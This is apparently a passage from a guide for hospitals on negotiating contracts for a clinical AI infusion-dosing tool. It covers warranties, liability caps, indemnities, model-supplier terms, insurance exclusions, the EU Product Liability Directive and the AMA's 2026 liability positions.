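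A *disclaimer* can remove the implied warranties, and the words "as is" are usually enough. Many contracts also state that they contain the whole agreement, which makes it hard to rely on a salesperson's promises. If the hospital chose the tool because of a claim in a demonstration, it should copy that claim into the contract.

An *exclusive remedy* limits what the hospital gets when the vendor breaks a warranty. The vendor might only have to repair the product or refund the fees for the affected period, about $33,000 for one month. American courts can set aside such a limit if it leaves the buyer with no real remedy, but the hospital would have to sue first.

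Most contracts also exclude indirect or consequential losses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, consequential losses include injuries to people caused by a breach of warranty, as well as the lost profits that buyers tend to think of. The vendor could argue that this exclusion covers the whole $3 million and that it owes nothing, whatever the cap. The contract should state that money the hospital pays to an injured patient is a direct loss.

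Whatever remains is subject to the *liability cap*, which is often one year's fees.

An *indemnity* is a separate promise by the vendor to cover the hospital's losses from specified claims by other people, normally including legal costs. The hospital doesn't have to prove that the vendor broke a warranty unless the indemnity requires it, but the indemnity covers only the kinds of claim it lists. The indemnity in the EU model clauses, for example, doesn't mention injury.

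The liability cap may also apply to the indemnity. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends exempting indemnities from the cap, because otherwise the customer pays whatever the injured person is owed above it. The article suggests a "supercap", a higher limit for specific kinds of harm, if the vendor refuses the exemption.

### What vendors and model suppliers usually promise

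In their standard business terms published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend customers against claims that their models' outputs infringed intellectual property. Apart from limited warranties, they provided their services "as is", without promising accurate outputs. They excluded indirect losses and generally capped liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppliers revise these terms often, so the hospital should ask for the version that currently binds its vendor.

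Product vendors tend to offer similar terms. In 2025 Stanford Law School published figures from TermScout, a contract-rating company, in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 38% capped the customer's. These figures cover vendors' contracts in general, so they are a better guide to a vendor's first offer than to what a hospital can negotiate.

An intellectual property indemnity does not help a patient who has received too much morphine. National Law Review advises customers to ask for an indemnity for inaccurate outputs as well, but warns that vendors may refuse. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says health care vendors may also resist broad indemnities where they use customers' data to improve models for other clients.

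Some vendors' terms leave the clinician responsible for the model's mistakes. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article, argues that broad disclaimers were tolerable for software that scheduled appointments but not for software that writes suicide risk assessments. It also suggests that investors ask each company how it divides liability with the clinician, because founders who can answer have thought about how their product might fail. Hospitals should ask vendors the same question before discussing price.

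### Three things a vendor can warrant

A vendor can promise that its system's outputs are correct, that the system's error rate stays below a set level on agreed tests, or that its failure handling works as specified.

The National Law Review recommends the first promise, a warranty that outputs will be accurate and free of known biases. For the infusion tool, the vendor would break it about 500 times a year. An honest vendor would refuse to sign or qualify the warranty so heavily that it promised little. A vendor that did sign would either charge for a risk it can't control or expect never to pay. The warranty is also hard to enforce because two pharmacists may disagree about the correct infusion rate. If the exclusive remedy is to redo the work, the hospital would get only a new recommendation, after the patient has already been harmed.

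An error rate is easier to price, because the vendor can estimate it from past tests. But proving a breach takes a lot of testing. Suppose the vendor warrants that no more than 0.1% of recommendations will be dangerous, and the parties test 3,000 independent cases. A tool that exactly meets the promise will make three dangerous errors on average, but by chance it will make six or more about 8% of the time. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, the contract has to set the breach threshold at seven errors. A tool with twice the promised error rate would reach that threshold only 39% of the time, and one with three times the rate would reach it 79% of the time.

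The error-rate warranty also doesn't cover individual injuries. A tool that makes 50 dangerous errors in 50,000 recommendations meets a 0.1% warranty, so the hospital has no claim under it for patients harmed by those errors. The warranty is most useful for reducing the fee or ending the contract when performance falls. National Law Review's *The Risk Landscape* (2026) warns that drift can erode a product's value "without triggering a clear breach", and an agreed error rate gives the hospital a way to establish a breach.

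The vendor can control its failure handling much better than its model's answers. It can promise, for example, that:

- the tool shows no rate when the laboratory connection is down
- the off switch removes every unconfirmed rate from the screen within 60 seconds
- no rate above a fixed dose limit reaches the nurse
- the log records the inputs, output and model version for every recommendation.

The hospital can test each promise in an afternoon, and a single failure proves a breach. The vendor can estimate the cost of keeping these promises because they depend mostly on its own software. After an injury, the hospital can check the logs to see whether a safeguard worked, so nobody has to explain why the language model chose a number. In the overnight overdose that followed a broken laboratory connection, the hospital would only have to show that the tool displayed a rate while the connection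 was down.

A promise that the model will "express uncertainty when appropriate" falls outside this group because it describes the model's behavior, which the hospital would have to test statistically, as it would an error rate.

| Warranty | Can the hospital measure it? | Can the vendor price it? | Can the hospital enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output is correct | Only by having experts judge each case | Hardly, since it will certainly break the promise | Rarely, because the vendor will refuse or qualify it |
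| Error rate stays below an agreed level | Yes, with thousands of cases | Yes, from past tests | Through lower fees or termination, but not for one patient's injury |
| Failure handling works as specified | Yes, with simple tests | Yes, it mostly controls the result | Yes, one logged failure is enough |

A patient can receive a dangerous dose even when every safeguard works as the failure-handling warranty promises, because the dose limits and patient caps miss about four of the tool's dangerous errors each year. The hospital should use most of its bargaining power to get the failure-handling warranties, set an error rate above which it can end the contract, and cover the remaining injuries with an indemnity. It should give up the warranty of correct outputs first.

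The buyer also has to exempt patient injuries from the exclusive remedy clause. Otherwise, it could prove that the tool ignored a broken connection and still receive only a refund.

### What the hospital recovers from a $3 million claim

The table assumes that the vendor is responsible for the whole loss.

| Terms and the vendor's finances | Vendor pays | Hospital is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Contract excludes patient injury as an indirect loss | $0 | $3 million |
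| Cap of one year's fees | $400,000 | $2.6 million |
| Cap of five years' fees | $2 million | $1 million |
| Injury indemnity outside the cap, vendor able to pay | $3 million | $0 |
| Same indemnity, vendor with $500,000 and no insurance for injuries | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

An unlimited indemnity from a small, uninsured vendor with only $500,000 gets the hospital a quarter of what it would recover from a solvent vendor whose liability is capped at five years' fees. The hospital might get even less, because lenders and other injured customers may also have claims on that $500,000.

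A cap can also be lower than it first appears. Suppose it equals the fees *paid* in the previous 12 months, and the hospital pays monthly. If the overdose happens after two payments, the cap is about $67,000. Many caps also apply to all claims together, so the hospital might recover nothing for a second patient's claim. The hospital should write the cap as a dollar amount for each claim.

The earlier risk estimates give a rough price for an injury indemnity, assuming that one in ten seriously harmed patients wins $3 million. Without the dose limits and patient caps, the tool seriously harms two patients a year, so the expected cost is $600,000 a year, or one and a half times the fee. With those checks, it seriously harms about one patient every six years, and the expected cost falls to $48,000 a year, or 12% of the fee. A vendor that refuses to install the checks therefore could not afford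 the indemnity.

The hospital can use the same method to decide what a higher cap is worth. With the checks in place, its share of the expected cost is about $41,600 a year under a cap of one year's fees and $16,000 under a cap of five years' fees. The higher cap saves about $25,600 a year on average, so the hospital could accept a price increase of that size. A small hospital might reasonably pay more, because it may not be able to survive a single loss of $2.6 million.

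### When the model supplier is at fault

Suppose the vendor sells the infusion tool to 100 hospitals for a total of $40 million a year and pays its model supplier $2 million. The vendor promises every hospital an uncapped indemnity for injuries. A fault in the model then leads to four successful claims worth $12 million.

If the supplier's liability is capped at 12 months' fees, the vendor can recover at most $2 million for all four claims together. It may recover nothing, since a supplier that provided its model "as is" may not have broken any promise. The vendor must then pay $10 million to $12 million itself for a fault it couldn't have repaired.

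The law firm Baker Botts describes a similar gap in its analysis of the March 2026 draft GSA clause. In its example, a 200-employee company sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company certifies that its model supplier complies with the whole clause, but its only agreement with that supplier is non-negotiable click-through terms. The firm warns that whistleblowers would sue the company that holds the contract, even though another company controls the technology.

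Vendors often disclaim liability for third-party components. National Law Review argues that customers should remove these disclaimers because the vendor chose the components and is best placed to check them. This is the right starting point for a hospital, which had no say in the choice of model. But a vendor that accepts liability may still be unable to pay a claim.

The hospital should ask to see the vendor's agreement with the supplier and compare the supplier's promises with the vendor's own. Where the vendor has promised more than the supplier has, the vendor needs insurance or enough money of its own to cover the difference. The hospital can also ask for the right to take over the vendor's claims against the supplier if the vendor fails, although the supplier's terms may forbid the transfer.

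A vendor could also lose access to the model, and any protection the supplier had offered, by breaking the supplier's usage rules. OpenAI's 2025 rules, for example, barred customers from using its models to give tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A vendor could break such a rule if a later version of the infusion tool set the pump without a nurse.

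### The dispute of late 2026

In most US states, health care providers are liable when a patient is harmed while the provider is using an AI tool, Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said at a conference (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He described a "standoff" between health systems and the labs that build the most advanced models over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals especially fear that agents could act outside protected systems and expose patients' records.

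The AMA wants physicians to carry less of the risk. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that physicians in an AMA survey ranked a clear liability framework as their top regulatory priority. The AMA's framework gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities, and the association presents it as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from AI's errors when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. According to Tanner, the underlying principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

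The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The vendor may promise to cover the hospital, but some contracts require the hospital to cover the vendor for claims that arise from using the product. Under such a clause, a patient could sue the vendor over a dangerous morphine rate, and the vendor could make the hospital pay. The hospital should delete the clause or limit it to harm that the hospital caused by misusing the tool.

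*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians who used an AI product as intended. The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Its policy is that hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors made by a specific product they require others to use.

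The AMA's argument is strongest when a physician can't check the inputs. One of its examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, much like the overnight overdose. But protecting physicians from liability wouldn't necessarily reduce the hospital's costs. If the hospital requires its staff to use the infusion tool, the AMA's policy would make the hospital one of the responsible parties. Compulsory insurance would help the hospital more, because it would reduce the risk that a vendor can't pay.

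Courts have not settled when AI developers are liable for harm their systems cause. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told them that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do.

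The Alabama case gives hospitals reason to question a sentence that many accept without discussion, that the clinician makes the final decision. This is a sensible instruction for nurses, but the vendor can also use it as a defense. National Law Review recommends that the contract specify how a customer's final authority affects the vendor's liability. The hospital could add that a nurse's confirmation of a rate does not reduce what the vendor owes if the tool displayed that rate in breach of a warranty.

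Patients could find it hard to get information about how an AI product works or to prove that it caused a bad outcome, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen said in remarks reported by Medical Brief. The hospital and the vendor may blame each other, and their contract may have shifted liability from one to the other. Michelle Mello of Stanford was more optimistic and thought courts were well equipped to resolve the legal issues. An indemnity that depends on proving the vendor's negligence would leave the hospital with many of the same problems as the patient.

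Alaap Shah, a health care lawyer, says existing laws apply to AI even though legislators didn't write them for it. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), which reports an interview with Shah, adds that a tool that influences a physician's decision may become relevant in a malpractice case. An indemnity can reimburse the hospital, but it doesn't remove the hospital's duty to the patient.

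### Why vendors refuse unlimited liability

Vendors have some good reasons to refuse unlimited liability. They don't control how many nurses are on a ward or whether the laboratory connection works. A single bad update can also injure patients at every hospital that uses the product, so the claims may arrive together. A company that has promised unlimited compensation to 100 hospitals could go bankrupt after paying the first few claims, leaving the other hospitals with nothing.

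A vendor that refuses to indemnify buyers for inaccurate outputs may agree to better error detection or more human review instead, according to National Law Review. For the infusion tool, the hospital should take the better detection. More human review could be a bad trade, since it adds work for the hospital and may give the vendor someone else to blame.

The hospital could instead tie the vendor's share to what went wrong:

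| What happened | Vendor's share | Vendor pays on a $3 million claim |
|---|---|---|
| A warranted safeguard failed | 100% | $3 million |
| Every safeguard worked, but the rate was outside the range that two pharmacists consider safe | 50% | $1.5 million |
| The rate was within that range, or staff deliberately bypassed a safeguard | 0% | $0 |

A supercap would limit the vendor's payments to $5 million per claim, and the vendor would carry insurance for the same amount. The percentages are only a starting point for negotiation. Their main advantage is that the hospital and the vendor can usually establish which row applies from the logs and two pharmacists' opinions, without a long argument about negligence. The vendor also has a reason to maintain its safeguards, because its share doubles if they fail.

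### Insurance that excludes AI, and insurance that covers it

A vendor can show a hospital many insurance certificates and still have no cover for an overdose. National Law Review recommends technology errors and omissions, cyber and media liability cover. These suit most software, but technology and cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury. General liability insurance normally covers bodily injury, but it may exclude professional services and now sometimes excludes AI.

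Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI in several kinds of policy, including professional liability. These exclusions apply only if the insurer adds them, so two vendors with the same type of policy may have very different protection.

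Other insurers are selling AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI tool underperforms. A single mistake isn't enough for a payout, but the policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Insurers can price this risk because they can test the model first. Such a policy might not pay, though, if the infusion tool injures a patient while performing as well as it always has.

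Malpractice insurance is closer to what a hospital needs because it covers harm to a particular patient. Doctronic, which is testing AI prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained it. Anderson told Tanner this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some shared liability, particularly for partly autonomous products. He also said Utah was considering shared liability.

The policy limit needs as much attention as the type of cover. Suppose the infusion tool's vendor is insured for up to $5 million a year in total. With 100 hospitals and the dose checks in place, the earlier assumptions give an average of 1.6 successful claims a year, totaling $4.8 million. That average is within the limit, but two or more claims in a year would exceed it, which would happen in almost half of all years.

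The hospital should ask for these terms:

- The insurer confirms in writing that the policy covers bodily injury caused by the product's AI outputs, including faults in the supplier's model.
- The contract states the minimum limit for each claim and for each year, and the vendor reports when claims have used up half of the annual limit.
- The policy names the hospital as an additional insured, which may let it claim from the insurer directly.
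- The vendor keeps the cover for several years after the contract ends, because many professional policies pay only for claims made while they are in force.

The hospital should also ask its own malpractice insurer whether the policy excludes claims involving AI. If it does, the hospital could owe the patient $3 million with no coverage from its own insurer or the vendor's.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

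In the European Union, an injured patient will soon have a stronger claim against the vendor itself. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The 1985 directive, which still applies to older products, left unclear whether software counted as a product.

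Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

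The infusion tool's manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. It can't limit its liability to an injured patient by contract, and a mistake by someone else, such as the nurse who confirmed the rate, doesn't reduce what it owes the patient. The model supplier could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

But only natural persons can claim for their own losses, which include those from death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. Someone who takes over the injured person's rights, such as an insurer that has paid the patient, can also claim. The hospital can't use the directive to recover the cost of extra pharmacists, an investigation or a replacement tool.

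A hospital also needs its contract because the patient may sue the hospital for negligent care instead. The contract and national law then determine whether the hospital can recover its losses from the vendor. The directive applies after someone has been harmed, and it doesn't require vendors to carry insurance or to give the hospital an off switch, logs or a repair deadline.

The directive can still help in negotiations. A vendor that sells in Europe already faces patient claims that it can't cap, so it needs insurance for them. The hospital can ask for an indemnity that matches this exposure, which should add less to the vendor's costs than a new obligation would.

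### What a buyer with little bargaining power can get

A small hospital probably won't persuade a large vendor to accept unlimited liability, but it can still ask for terms that cost the vendor little, starting with the failure-handling warranties. A vendor that believes its off switch works should be willing to promise that it does. The hospital can also ask for copies of the logs, an insurance certificate, and the right to end the contract without penalty if a safeguard fails. National Law Review recommends termination rights for drift and for consistently inaccurate outputs. These rights help a small buyer because it can use them without first winning a lawsuit.

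Holding back part of the fee is another cheap protection. If the hospital withholds 10%, or $40,000, until the tool passes its yearly shutdown test, the vendor has to ask for that money, and the hospital doesn't have to sue to get it back if the tool fails.

Joint purchasing can win better terms. Most American hospitals already buy supplies through group purchasing organizations, which negotiate for many members at once. Suppose 20 hospitals buy the infusion tool together for $8 million a year. If the cap equals one year of the whole group's fees, a $3 million claim fits well under it. The vendor's total liability is still limited, so this cap is easier for it to accept than 20 uncapped indemnities.

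The hospitals would share that limit, so a bad update that injured patients at several of them could use it up. They should agree in advance how to divide the money, perhaps by reserving a minimum amount for each member. The group could also pay one lawyer to review the vendor's insurance and the vendor's agreement with the model supplier, a review few small hospitals could afford alone.

A hospital that has to buy alone can ask for the liability terms the vendor gives its largest hospital customer. If the vendor refuses even the inexpensive terms, the hospital can limit its exposure by using the tool only for drugs where a wrong rate is unlikely to cause serious injury, and leaving drugs such as morphine to the pharmacists.
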